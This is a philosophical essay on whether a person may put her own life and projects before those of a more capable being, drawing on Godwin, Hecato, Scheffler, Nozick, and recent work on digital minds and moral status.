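# Putting one's own life and projects before those of a more capable being

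## The question, and the distinctions it depends on

Moral philosophers disagree about how far a person may favour her own life and projects over the good of others. One version of the disagreement is about whether she must give way to a more capable being, meaning one whose powers of thought and action far exceed hers. Such a being might do more with her food, her money or her remaining years than she could, and might enjoy them more too.

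Impartialists think she often does. They judge from the impartial standpoint, from which everyone's interests count by their size, whoever has them, so a life gets no extra weight for being hers. Utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to do whatever produces the most welfare overall, is the best-known example. Opponents of impartialism reply that she may keep what she has and get on with her life, at least up to some limit, even when yielding would be better overall.

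### Godwin's fire and Hecato's plank

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin, the English novelist and founder of philosophical anarchism, imagined a burning palace with two people inside and time to rescue only one. They are a chambermaid and Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write *Telemachus*, which Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of error and vice. Godwin held that the rescuer must save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own mother (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *William Godwin*, 2000). He also held that the chambermaid, if the choice were hers, ought to choose Fénelon's life over her own.

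In later editions of *Political Justice*, Godwin changed the chambermaid to a valet and the mother to a father, but kept the argument. He wrote that for the valet to put himself before the archbishop "would have been a breach of justice". He then asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that should entitle anyone to overrule an impartial judgement. A man's father may be a fool or a liar, Godwin argued, and their relationship does not change that.

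The demand on the valet follows from Godwin's general view of duty, which is that a person must do everything in his power for the general good. He wrote, "I hold my person as a trust in behalf of mankind". He thought people should still look after themselves, because each person is part of the whole whose good is at issue, and because someone who stays alive and healthy can usually do more good in twenty years than in one. But these are reasons to preserve oneself as a means to the general good, so in the rare case where a man's death would do more good than his life, he should be content to die.

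Godwin later softened some of this. In 1800 he listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among his book's errors, and he came to give family feeling a large role in ordinary life, but he never gave up the fire case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Godwin, when the clergyman Samuel Parr attacked his doctrine, Godwin regretted only that he had not used a more persuasive example, the Roman Brutus executing his two sons.

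A much older set of cases suggests a different view. In *De Officiis*, a treatise on duties written in 44 BC (translated by Walter Miller, 1913), Cicero reports some shipwreck puzzles from the Stoic philosopher Hecato. Hecato says that a wise man may not pull a plank away from a fool who has got hold of it, because that would be unjust. Nor may the ship's owner take the plank on the ground that the ship was his. If there are two wise men and the plank will hold only one, Hecato thinks it should go to the man whose life is worth more, either for his own sake or for his country's. If they are equal in both respects, they should settle it as if by lot.

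Hecato says that a wise man may not take a plank from a fool who is using it to stay afloat, even though Stoics think the gap between a wise man and a fool is about as wide as a gap between two people can be. But when two wise men hold the same plank, he says the one whose life is worth less should let go. He does not ask whether the fool ought to offer his plank to the wise man, which is almost exactly what Godwin asked about the chambermaid.

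### Reasons, duties and permissions

Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995), in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics*, revisited the quarrel between Godwin and his critics and concluded that the modern debate about impartiality adds little to it. That seems too severe in one respect, because later philosophers drew a distinction that makes the question about "my" much clearer.

An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, whatever their relation to the thing at stake, while an agent-relative reason is one that a particular agent has because of their relation to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. Suppose I have a reason to ring a friend because the call will make her happy. If all that matters is that the call will make *someone* happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and I would have as much reason to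 ring a stranger whom the call would please equally. If it matters that she is *my* friend, the reason is agent-relative.

Thomas Nagel's test is to write out the general principle behind the reason. For any person *p* and any act *A*, the two candidates are:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

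The reason in the principle about the friend is agent-relative because *p* appears in the "if" clause. In Philip Pettit's version, which doesn't use general principles, a reason is agent-relative when nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. His examples include the facts that an action is in *his* interest and that it is to the advantage of *his* children. So Godwin was asking, in effect, whether such facts ever give anyone a reason that the impartial one does not outweigh.

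The distinction also exposes a gap in one of Godwin's arguments. Godwin argued that two men cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other. This works if preferring someone means judging him to be the better man, but it fails if each man has an agent-relative reason to help the person who helped him. In that case their preferences are as compatible as two people each ringing their own friend. Godwin's argument therefore assumes that there are no such reasons, though pointing this out does not show that there are.

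Reasons differ from duties. A person has a duty to do something when it would be wrong for her not to do it, such as returning a borrowed ladder when her neighbour wants it back. She has a permission to do something when doing it would not be wrong. The permissions that matter here also allow her not to do it, as with spending a free afternoon in the garden.

Two further terms come from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. An agent-centred prerogative is a permission, within limits, not to bring about the impartially best outcome when doing so would demand too great a sacrifice from the agent. It allows a woman to spend her Saturdays playing the cello even though she could do more good at the local food bank. An agent-centred restriction is a prohibition on doing certain things to others even when doing them would have the best outcome. For example, one may not steal twenty pounds from a colleague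 to give to a famine appeal, even if the money would do much more good there.

A prerogative concerns what an agent may decline to give up, while a restriction concerns what others may not do to her. The two are easy to confuse because both get in the way of producing the best result. Hecato's verdict on the fool's plank is a restriction on the wise man. Someone could accept it and still think the fool ought to let go. Someone could also think that the fool may hold on and that the wise man may try to take the plank.

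Finally, an act is supererogatory if it is morally good but not required, such as giving a kidney to a stranger or giving up a weekend to help a new neighbour move in. Godwin thought no act was supererogatory. If a neighbour needs ten pounds that I can spare, and nobody could use the money better, then on his view the neighbour has as complete a right to it as if he held my signed bond. Godwin concluded that it is "impossible for me to confer upon any man a favour". He barely allowed a choice between two needy people either, since he thought it scarcely possible for their claims to be exactly equal. So on his view a chambermaid who dies for Fénelon has only done her duty. Most people would call her a hero, and they can be right only if she was morally free to refuse.

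### Three ways in which a being may surpass us

"Fénelon is the greater of the two" could mean that he is more capable, in that he thinks, writes and teaches better than the chambermaid. It could mean that he has more at stake, so that death would take more from him than from her. Or it could mean that he has higher moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests count for its own sake and perhaps determines how much they count. If his interests counted for more, the same injury would matter more if it happened to him than to her.

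Godwin moved quickly from capability to capacity for welfare (how good a life a being can have), and from there to worth. He argued that a man is worth more than a beast because higher faculties make him "capable of a more refined and genuine happiness", and that Fénelon was worth more than the valet "in the same manner". By this reasoning, a being as far above Fénelon as Fénelon is above a beast would have a stronger claim than Fénelon to be rescued.

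Godwin brings in the readers of *Telemachus* only after this, as "another ground of preference". Lamb, in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006), takes that phrase literally and finds two separate arguments in the passage, one from Fénelon's worth and one from the general good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Godwin instead treats the judgement of worth in the fire case as rigorously consequentialist, so that some people have higher moral value if and only if they contribute more to the general good. Lamb's reading fits the passage better, since Godwin ties worth to faculties and happiness before he mentions anyone else's benefit. Lamb's further suggestion, that this worth is a matter of desert for past virtue, is weaker because, as he notes himself, Godwin writes elsewhere in the book that "there is no such thing as desert".

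The readers' gains should be considered separately from the rest because they do not make Fénelon superior to anyone. If he has already finished *Telemachus* and will write nothing more, and the chambermaid is carrying the only manuscript, then the general good favours saving her, even though he is still by far the more capable of the two.

If we set aside Fénelon's readers, small changes to the case separate the three kinds of superiority. Suppose Fénelon is old and has a month to live, while the chambermaid is twenty and healthy. He is more capable, but she almost certainly has more to lose. If we replace her with a baby who has seventy good years ahead, the baby can do almost nothing, yet may have more at stake than anyone else in the building. Now suppose that Fénelon and the chambermaid would each lose the same amount of good life. An impartialist who counts interests by their size alone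 has to call it a tie, however brilliant Fénelon is. To break the tie in his favour, one would have to claim that an equal loss counts for more when it is his. This is a claim about moral status, and most people would reject it between two human beings.

So anyone who argues for yielding to a more capable being has to specify which kind of superiority they are relying on. Greater intelligence does not by itself establish that the being has more to lose, or that its losses matter more.

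### A permission to prefer oneself

The thesis opposed to Godwin's is that when a more capable being would gain from what a person has, she may, within limits, put her own life and projects first, even if yielding would be better from an impartial standpoint. This is a prerogative in the sense above. The chambermaid does no wrong if she heads for the door. She also does no wrong, and may do something magnificent, if she stays behind so that Fénelon can get out.

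Ethical egoism is a different view. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on reasons describes, it holds that an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote that agent's own welfare. Egoism therefore turns self-preference into a requirement. Suppose the chambermaid would be better off alive than dead. An egoist then has to say that she has no reason to die for Fénelon and that her sacrifice would therefore be a mistake. Under the permission, by contrast, she can regard Fénelon's life as a strong reason to stay behind, and even admire people who act on such reasons, without having a duty to act on it herself.

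The thesis is also distinct from the claim that the chambermaid's own good is impartially more important. If it were, everyone would have a reason to put her first, so the rescuer ought to pass Fénelon by, and Fénelon ought to stand aside for her. Her permission to put her own life first implies neither. If the rescuer is a stranger to them both, his own life isn't at stake in the choice, and he may well have to save Fénelon. So one can accept Godwin's verdict about the rescuer and reject his verdict about the chambermaid.

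Fénelon has the permission too, which reveals a drawback of the view. If both of them may run for a door that only one can reach in time, the permission does not determine which of them should live, whereas Godwin's principle does, at least when the facts are known. The permission also does not entitle either of them to hold the other back, because restrictions govern what they may do to each other.

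Godwin wanted to rid morality of arbitrary distinctions, above all those of birth and rank, and "my" seemed to him to be another. A duke who expects to be rescued first because he is a duke gives no reason that anyone else need respect. If the chambermaid may save herself because the life is hers, her defender has to explain how that differs from the duke's appeal to his title. Part of the answer is that, unlike the duke's privilege, her permission extends to everyone, including Fénelon. But a rule that applies to everyone can still be a bad one, so her defender also has to explain what about a person's relation to her own life could justify the permission.

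## Does greater capability give a being a stronger claim?

The chambermaid needs a permission to put herself first only if Fénelon's claim is stronger than hers. If their claims are equal, the outcome is no worse when she heads for the door, and even a strict impartialist has nothing to hold against her. To conclude that she should yield because he is more capable, one needs three steps:

1. A more capable being surpasses a person in some respect, such as reasoning or foresight.
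2. Surpassing her in that respect gives its interests more weight than hers.
3. When their interests conflict, the weightier interest should win.

Step 1 is true by definition. Believers in an agent-centred prerogative reject step 3, at least where the lighter interest is the agent's own. Step 2 is also doubtful. If two patients need the same antibiotic, a nurse doesn't choose between them by who is better at algebra. Someone who thinks capability matters has to explain how it adds weight, whether by giving the more capable being more welfare to lose or a higher moral status.

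### Nozick's utility monster

The best-known example of a being with more welfare at stake is the utility monster, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gains far more well-being from whatever other people give up than they lose. Suppose a woman has a loaf of bread that would bring her ten units of well-being and the monster a thousand. If she gives it to the monster, total well-being is 990 units higher than if she eats it. The monster never gets full, so total well-being also rises if she gives up her next loaf, her coat and eventually her life. Utilitarianism therefore requires her to give up all of them. Nozick found this unacceptable and used the monster to argue against utilitarianism.

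The utility monster's claim comes entirely from how much it would gain, so it doesn't have to be clever. Even a slug would have the same claim if it gained as much. The monster therefore isn't really an example of greater capability giving a being a stronger claim.

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit observed that it is difficult to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. But he pointed out that large numbers of people lead to similar results, and a million extra people with ordinary lives are easy to imagine. If their interests add up, they can outweigh one person's without any of them being a utility monster.

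### How a being could gain more than a human

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers may one day be able to build something like Nozick's monster in software. They avoid the word "monster" because it might insult such beings. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and "super-patient" for one with superhuman moral status. They describe nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary.

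Two of these concern the number of digital minds and the energy they need. People can copy software quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population grows in centuries. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Many of these minds might also be deleted early, because their owners could put the hardware to better use by running a newer version. If dying young is a great misfortune for a being that could have lived for centuries, these minds would have an especially strong claim to more time.

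Speed is another way a being could have a stronger claim. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Such a mind could experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom hold that subjective years are the right measure of how much it gains from a longer life.

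Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Human pleasures evolved to make our ancestors reproduce, not to make them happy, so they fade with boredom and habit, and hunger and libido regulate many of them. Designers could leave out those limits and, more speculatively, create pleasures that no human brain can have. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance of having offspring, whereas no single meal or mating affects its chances as much. Our worst pains may therefore have evolved to be more intense than our best pleasures. A designed mind might have pleasures as intense as those pains.

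Some philosophers think that well-being consists in getting what one wants. If so, designers could produce a great deal of it by making minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Designing minds with superhumanly *strong* wishes is harder, because it isn't clear what would make a wish that strong. In standard decision theory, a utility function *u* represents an agent's preferences among options, including risky ones. But for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, the function *au* + *b* represents the same preferences. If we multiply all of a being's utilities by a thousand, its choices stay the same, so we can't infer from its choices that it wants things a thousand times more than we do.

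We therefore need a further rule to compare the strength of two agents' wishes on one scale. Some rules give every agent equal weight, which mostly excludes super-beneficiaries of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom object that such rules may give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that they leave out the emotional signs we ordinarily use to judge how badly someone wants something.

Their remaining two ways concern achievement and size. Some theories of well-being hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whatever its owner feels about them. A digital mind could know more than any human, and could pursue more elaborate projects without getting tired or distracted. As for size, if welfare grows faster than resource use as minds get bigger, the best use of resources is to build a few very large minds, and if it grows more slowly, to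 build vast numbers of tiny ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to produce the most welfare for the resources they use.

Few items on this list have to do with capability. A mind can need few resources to run, be easy to copy or take delight in almost anything without being intelligent. Knowledge and achievement are the clearest exceptions, because a more capable being can have more of them. And if tiny minds benefit most from a given amount of resources, step 2 is backwards, since a vastly intelligent being would then have to give up its resources to many beings about as intelligent as insects.

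Getting more well-being from a resource is also different from having more to lose. If a woman and a digital mind both want the same electricity, it matters how much well-being each would get from it. But if both are in Godwin's burning palace, what matters is how much of a life each would lose, and a digital mind that made a backup copy this morning might lose only the hours since then.

### Doubts about the extra welfare

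Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, proposes a theory that would secure humans some resources even in a world with super-beneficiaries. He also mentions a doubt, which he credits to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, about whether a being whose speed lets it live through more subjective years must have more well-being as a result.

Suppose a mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and listens to music for one second, which feels to it like about seventeen minutes. Shulman and Bostrom would count seventeen minutes of enjoyment, but a sceptic might count one second of enjoyment that merely seemed long. Shulman and Bostrom seem right about goods that consist in getting something done. If the mind writes a symphony in that second, the achievement counts in full, however little time it took. The answer is less clear for a simple pleasant feeling, because nothing happens in it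 that a faster mind could fit more of into a second.

If the sceptic is right, super-beneficiaries could still arise in the other ways, and Shulman and Bostrom stress that having so many makes their conclusion more robust. That's true only up to a point, because all nine ways would fail if digital minds can't have well-being. Hong describes whether they can as an open question and sets it aside for the sake of argument.

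Shulman and Bostrom reply, in effect, that it is fairly uncontroversial that a digital mind could have preferences, since we can attribute preferences to a system from its behaviour without deciding whether it is conscious. But a mind whose wishes are easily satisfied needs little from others. If all it wants is for fourteen stars to exist, its wish is already met, and a woman who gives it her bread does nothing for it. One might argue that somebody should create many such minds, but that is a separate question from whether she should give way to one that already exists.

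### Are there ranks above personhood?

If the woman and the more capable being would lose the same amount, only a higher moral status could give the being the stronger claim. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who holds that we should weight an interest by the moral status of whoever has it, and that this status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. In the simplest version, we multiply the size of the interest by the status, so a pain of size ten counts as ten in a being with a status of one and as thirty in a being with a status of three.

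Whether a more capable being would have a higher status depends on how status is related to capacities. On a degree view, a being's status rises with its level of the relevant capacity. On a threshold view, any being with enough of that capacity has full status, and having more makes no difference. Similarly, someone who passes a driving test without a fault gets the same licence as someone who barely passes.

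In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Buchanan (2009) defends a threshold view of moral status. He assumes that all persons have equal status, where a person is a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. He thinks that making a person much better at practical reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with higher status. He admits that there might be a higher status that we have failed to imagine, but he doesn't find this convincing unless someone can describe what a being would need to qualify for it.

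The threshold is attractive mainly because it explains why human beings are equals. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers a strict degree view on which a person's protection against being sacrificed for others is proportional to her capacity for autonomy. He says he knows of nobody who holds it. On this view, a reflective, self-controlled woman would have a stronger right to life than her impulsive sister.

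But the threshold looks lopsided. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports an objection from the philosopher Stan Husi. Taking some rationality away from a being near the threshold lowers its status dramatically, but adding the same amount doesn't change its status. Husi finds this too implausible to take seriously without a compelling reason. Buchanan's view supplies one. If people are equals because they can answer to one another, then someone's status depends on whether she can do this at all, and being unusually good at it needn't raise her status. A driving test is just as lopsided, and people accept this because a licence only certifies that a driver is safe enough.

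Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks Buchanan's response to the worry about higher status fails. Many people believe that chimpanzees have lower status than persons because they have less mental capacity. If so, it is at least worth asking whether beings with much greater mental capacity than ours would have higher status. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, uses Douglas's classification of thresholds to explain why the equality of human beings doesn't settle the question. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities changes a being's status. Above a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but sufficiently large ones might.

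Agar compares weak thresholds to the placement test at a Spanish school. Students can vary a good deal and still belong in the intermediate class, but a big enough improvement would move them up to the advanced class. Perhaps every human being is in the intermediate class. Nobody has met anyone whose practical reasoning is far outside the human range, so our equality is consistent with both kinds of threshold.

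So Buchanan can't rule out a higher status just by pointing to human equality. It doesn't follow that there is one.

### Agar's case for a higher status

Agar thinks that a status higher than ours probably exists. He calls beings that would have it post-persons and the rest of us mere persons. We already recognise three levels of status: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Agar argues that practical reasoning has no upper limit, so an endless range of possible minds lies above us. We find three levels in the small part of the range we know, so it would be surprising if the rest contained no more. He compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whose supporters extrapolate from only one inhabited planet, while he extrapolates from three known levels.

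Three levels of moral status are few to generalize from, and it is doubtful that rocks occupy one of them. If "zero status" just means that rocks don't matter morally, only two levels remain. The steps between the levels are also a problem for Agar. A sheep outranks a rock because it can feel, which a rock can't do at all. On Buchanan's account, a person outranks a sheep because a person can answer for what they do, not merely because they are cleverer. If the pattern continues, we should expect a higher status to depend on another new capacity, rather than on being better at the things we already do.

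One can also explain the three levels without ranks. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes the Interests Model, which David DeGrazia tentatively defends. On this model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. If we can save either a man or a dog, we should normally save the man, because he has more at stake. The model also explains Agar's other examples, since a rock has nothing at stake. On this view, a brilliant being that would lose no more than a human has no stronger claim.

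Agar answers Buchanan's demand for a description of the higher status by arguing that, if the status depends on a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity can't properly understand it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can write out the key steps of the proof. Similarly, someone who really understood post-persons' reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would then be a post-person herself. On this view, we shouldn't be surprised that we can't describe what we lack. Agar recommends deferring to the judgement of sincere beings who are cognitively superior to us, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, even though it still seems absurd to him.

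David Wasserman, a bioethicist then at Yeshiva University, doubts that we would have good reason to defer to superior beings, or that they would be likely to conclude in good faith that they outrank us. He thinks Agar expects far too much of moral expertise, even for someone who believes in objective moral truths. Agar appeals to the philosopher Michael Smith, but Wasserman points out that Smith mentions only a gradual convergence of opinion about matters such as slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women.

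Smith's examples are also awkward for Agar because in each of them people came to agree that a supposed difference in rank was not real. The comparison with mathematics is too generous. Mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, and anyone who doubts it can work through a short proof. Post-persons would be ruling in their own favour, on grounds that nobody else could check. Agar stipulates that they are sincere, but many aristocrats have also sincerely believed that they were superior.

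### What a higher status would license

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and asks what difference a higher status would make. Most people, he says, don't think that persons are inviolable, because they would allow the killing of one innocent person to save enough others. If it takes about a thousand, McMahan finds it plausible that one could kill an innocent person to save rather fewer supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900, and that killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

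Those premiums make a supra-person's life worth between 1.05 and two ordinary lives, a much smaller gap than most people see between a human and a sheep. Some of the premium may not be due to status, since McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so they would lose more by dying. If we suppose their lives are only as long and as happy as ours, the premium is much harder to defend.

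Agar expects the gap to be far larger. His post-persons respect everyone's moral status perfectly, so they harm mere persons only when morally justified, but he thinks they would often be justified. We allow the sacrifice of persons, if at all, only in "supreme emergencies", to prevent enormous harm. But we sacrifice animals for mere benefits, as when researchers perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar calls such occasions "supreme opportunities" and thinks post-persons would find many that called for sacrificing mere persons. He concludes that we shouldn't create post-persons, because we have no duty to bring such needy beings into existence and their needs won't arise if we don't.

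The important question is why persons are currently safe from being sacrificed for supreme opportunities. It may be because they can reason practically, which they could still do after post-persons arrived. Or it may be because they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how we treat other beings of lower status. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys both rank below persons and lack a person's ability to reason, so these examples fit either explanation equally well. Agar's explanation also has the strange implication that a woman in Leeds could become a legitimate subject for lethal experiments because a post-person was born in Lisbon, although nothing about her had changed.

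Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion that we shouldn't create them. Agar argues that mere persons would get little in return for their sacrifices, since animals get little in return for theirs. Douglas replies that people often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He argues that we should instead consider a world in which people treat animals only as morality allows, and that we don't know whether animals in that world would be worse off because we exist.

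Douglas argues that even if post-persons did leave us worse off, the value of their lives might outweigh the harm. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals will suffer as a result, but it isn't clear that the observer should refuse, since the persons will often have rich and fulfilling lives.

Agar objects to creating post-persons because he thinks that, once they existed, their needs should take precedence over ours. His position therefore doesn't support people who want to put themselves first. He says that mere persons would have no complaint against the post-persons who sacrificed them, only against whoever had created the post-persons. If a person may refuse to give up her life for a post-person, Agar has overstated part of the danger. The rest would remain, because the post-person could still be permitted to take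 her life.

Gray thinks that radically enhanced people would have a lower moral status than ours, even if their inner lives were more valuable. He thinks moral status depends on vulnerability, and he expects enhanced people to be less vulnerable because they will control their own moods and dull their own pain, perhaps using light-sensitive proteins that allow a computer to switch particular neurons on and off. This seems to confuse how much protection someone needs with how much she matters. Wearing a suit of armour makes a woman less vulnerable, but it doesn't make her matter less. Gray's prediction is more useful as a point about welfare. If a being can switch off its pain, it loses less from an injury than we do, so we may have the stronger claim to painkillers.

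### Schwitzgebel's three paths

In *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel sets out three ways in which a being could come to matter more than a human. One is that it might have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity for friendship and creative play. But Schwitzgebel notes that we don't think people with stronger feelings deserve more moral consideration than placid people, or more rational people more than less rational ones. If a certain level of these things is enough for full moral standing, superhumans above that level would be our moral equals.

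He thinks there are two ways around this. A being might have so much more of the relevant quality that it became different in kind, like Agar's student who moves up a class. Or it might have the same formal status as we do but deserve more weight in practice, because its experiences were so much richer that it had more to lose.

Schwitzgebel's second path is through a capacity we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Perhaps turtles matter because they can feel, and we matter more because we can also follow ethical norms. A being with some further property might then matter more than we do. Someone who thinks only one thing gives a being moral standing can dismiss this, but Schwitzgebel points out that if several things do, we have no clear reason to think humans have all of them. The point is fair and fits the pattern in Agar's examples better than Agar's own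 talk of improved reasoning does, but it shows only that such a being might be possible. If a clever being demanded a woman's food, its cleverness would not be evidence that it had the further property.

The third path raises the problem of how many people a being counts as. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge some or all of them. He likes the principle that each person counts for one, but he can't say whether the monster is one person, a hundred people or something in between. He suspects that there may be no definite answer, and that we might count it as one for some purposes and as more than one for others.

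If a being splits into a hundred copies, whether it counts as one or a hundred seems to depend on the purpose of the count. In elections, the copies should count as one voter, or the being could win any vote by splitting. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her vote with her duplicates. For pain, the copies should count as a hundred, at least while they are separate, because a hundred burned hands hurt more than one. Death is the hardest case. If one copy dies an hour after splitting off and the other ninety-nine merge again, perhaps the being has lost only an hour of memories. If the copies have lived apart for thirty years, with different friends and work, the death of one seems much more like the death of a person.

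In a 2025 review, Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong charge that recent books adopt principles that would radically lower the priority of humans and then play this down. Under "equal consideration for equal interests", the interests of other beings can outweigh those of humans if their interests are larger or they are far more numerous. This is easy to miss because the phrase sounds like a guarantee of human equality. A writer who dislikes that result can abandon the principle, or keep it as an account of which outcome is best and argue that people don't always have to bring about the best outcome.

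### When a permission is needed

Suppose that a woman owns the last dose of a medicine that she and a far more capable being both need to survive. If they would lose equally good lives, and if all persons have the same status, the being's greater capability adds nothing to its claim. She can take the medicine without needing a prerogative to favor herself, because giving it away would not make the outcome better. If neither of them owned the medicine, fairness might require them to draw lots, as Hecato recommended for his two equally valuable wise men, but she still wouldn't have to step aside. If the being has a backup copy and would lose only an afternoon, an impartialist should tell the being to step aside.

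She does need a prerogative if their losses are the same but the being has higher status. The arguments for higher status are weak, so this case may never arise, though nobody has shown that it can't. She also needs one if the medicine could save a hundred ordinary minds, assuming that their claims can be added together, even though none of them has a stronger claim than hers. She needs one too if the being would spend its remaining years curing other people's diseases. There the extra weight comes from the patients, as it comes from the readers of *Telemachus* in Godwin's argument.

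A person's prerogative to put her own life first helps her less with things that aren't hers to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a government that shares out public money according to who would benefit most might pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's. Her permission to keep what she has doesn't entitle her to a share of that money.

The most serious case is when the being has more to lose, say a thousand good years to her forty. Buchanan's threshold doesn't help her, even if he is right about it. Equal status means that the same loss counts the same whoever suffers it, but the being would lose more. From the impartial standpoint the being should have the medicine, and she may keep it only if she has a prerogative strong enough to let her favor her own life when the being would lose 960 more years than she would.

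## Scheffler's prerogative and what it permits against a being with more at stake

If a woman with forty good years left keeps the medicine from a being with a thousand, the being loses twenty-five times what she would have lost. Whether she may keep it depends on how much extra weight she may give to her own life. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposed a way to measure that weight.

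Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, the view that everyone must always bring about the best outcome they can, judged impartially. Scheffler keeps the impartial ranking of outcomes but drops the requirement to always bring about the best one. What he calls a hybrid theory always permits a person to bring about the best outcome and often requires it, but she has a prerogative not to when it would require too great a sacrifice from her. He adds no agent-centred restrictions, so on his theory it is never wrong to do what is best overall, even when that means harming someone.

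Like Godwin, later consequentialists told people to look after themselves for the sake of the general good. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that each person knows her own wants best and has the most chances to satisfy them. Scheffler insists that this argument doesn't give her a prerogative, because it lets her favour herself only where doing so produces the most good.

### Why a protected zone won't do

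The crudest way to give people room for their own lives would be to exempt them from morality part of the time. Scheffler imagines a rule that requires each person to produce the best outcomes for, say, fifty per cent of the time and lets her do anything for the rest. Suppose the woman's free days are the odd-numbered dates. She must hand over the medicine and die if the being asks for it on the fourteenth, but if it asks on the fifteenth, she may refuse and may also destroy the being's own supply for fun.

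Scheffler thinks such a zone would give people both too little and too much. It would fail to protect integrity, by which he means a consistent relation between a person's values and her actions, because it would split her into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist who take turns. It would also set no limits on what the egoist may do. A sadist who tortures political prisoners for a living may have a thoroughly consistent personality, but morality need not permit his career.

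### The formula and its arithmetic

Scheffler's prerogative limits how much morality can require a person to sacrifice. It lets each person give her own interests more weight than other people's, by some fixed multiple. She may then choose a worse outcome, as long as no alternative is better by more than that multiple of what she would have to sacrifice to bring it about.

The sentence in which he spells this out is hard to follow. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, calls it garbled, since on a literal reading it compares the difference between two amounts with a proportion. He offers a clearer version, and Scheffler later restated the view in much the same way. A person may count her own gains and losses at up to *M* times their real size. She may therefore refuse to help if

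*L* ≤ *M* × *c*

where *L* is what others lose if she refuses and *c* is what helping would cost her.

Suppose *M* is 10 and the woman would lose 50 units of well-being by giving up the medicine. She may count her loss as 500. If the being would lose 400 units without the medicine, she may refuse, even though refusing leaves total well-being 350 units lower than giving it up would. If the being would lose 5,000, she must hand the medicine over.

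A strict consequentialist sets *M* at 1, so the woman would have to yield to any being with more than 50 units to lose. With no limit on *M*, she could refuse however much others would lose. She also needn't use the full multiplier. If she counts her life at its impartial weight and gives the medicine to the being that would lose 400, her act is supererogatory. Ten is only an example value for *M*. Scheffler leaves open how large it should be and calls the suggestion of mathematical precision "wholly artificial".

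Many demands aren't all or nothing, so it also matters which alternatives she has to compare. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, gives the example of a donor with three options:

| Option | Value of the outcome | Cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Donate everything | 100 | 10 |
| Donate most of it | 99 | 1 |
| Donate nothing | 50 | 0 |

Suppose *M* is 6. Scheffler's wording makes the donor compare giving nothing with every better option, not only the best one. The best option would improve the outcome by 50 units at a sacrifice of 10, which she may count as 60, so that comparison alone would let her give nothing. But donating most of her money would improve the outcome by 49 units at a sacrifice of 1, which she may count only as 6, so she has to give at least that much. She may stop there, since the last unit of good would require a further sacrifice of 9.

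Mulgan prefers this option-by-option reading, and he seems right. A woman with a full larder can't justify refusing the being a slice of bread by saying that giving up the whole larder would ruin her.

### A being whose stakes keep growing

For any finite *M*, the woman must yield to a being that stands to lose more than *M* times what she does. At *M* = 10, she may count her forty years as only four hundred, so she has to give the medicine to the being with a thousand years ahead of it. An *M* of 25 would just let her keep it. But Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds might live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. If she and such a mind both needed something that would keep one of them alive for forty calendar years, the mind would stand to lose 40,000 subjective years, and she could take it only if *M* were at least 1,000.

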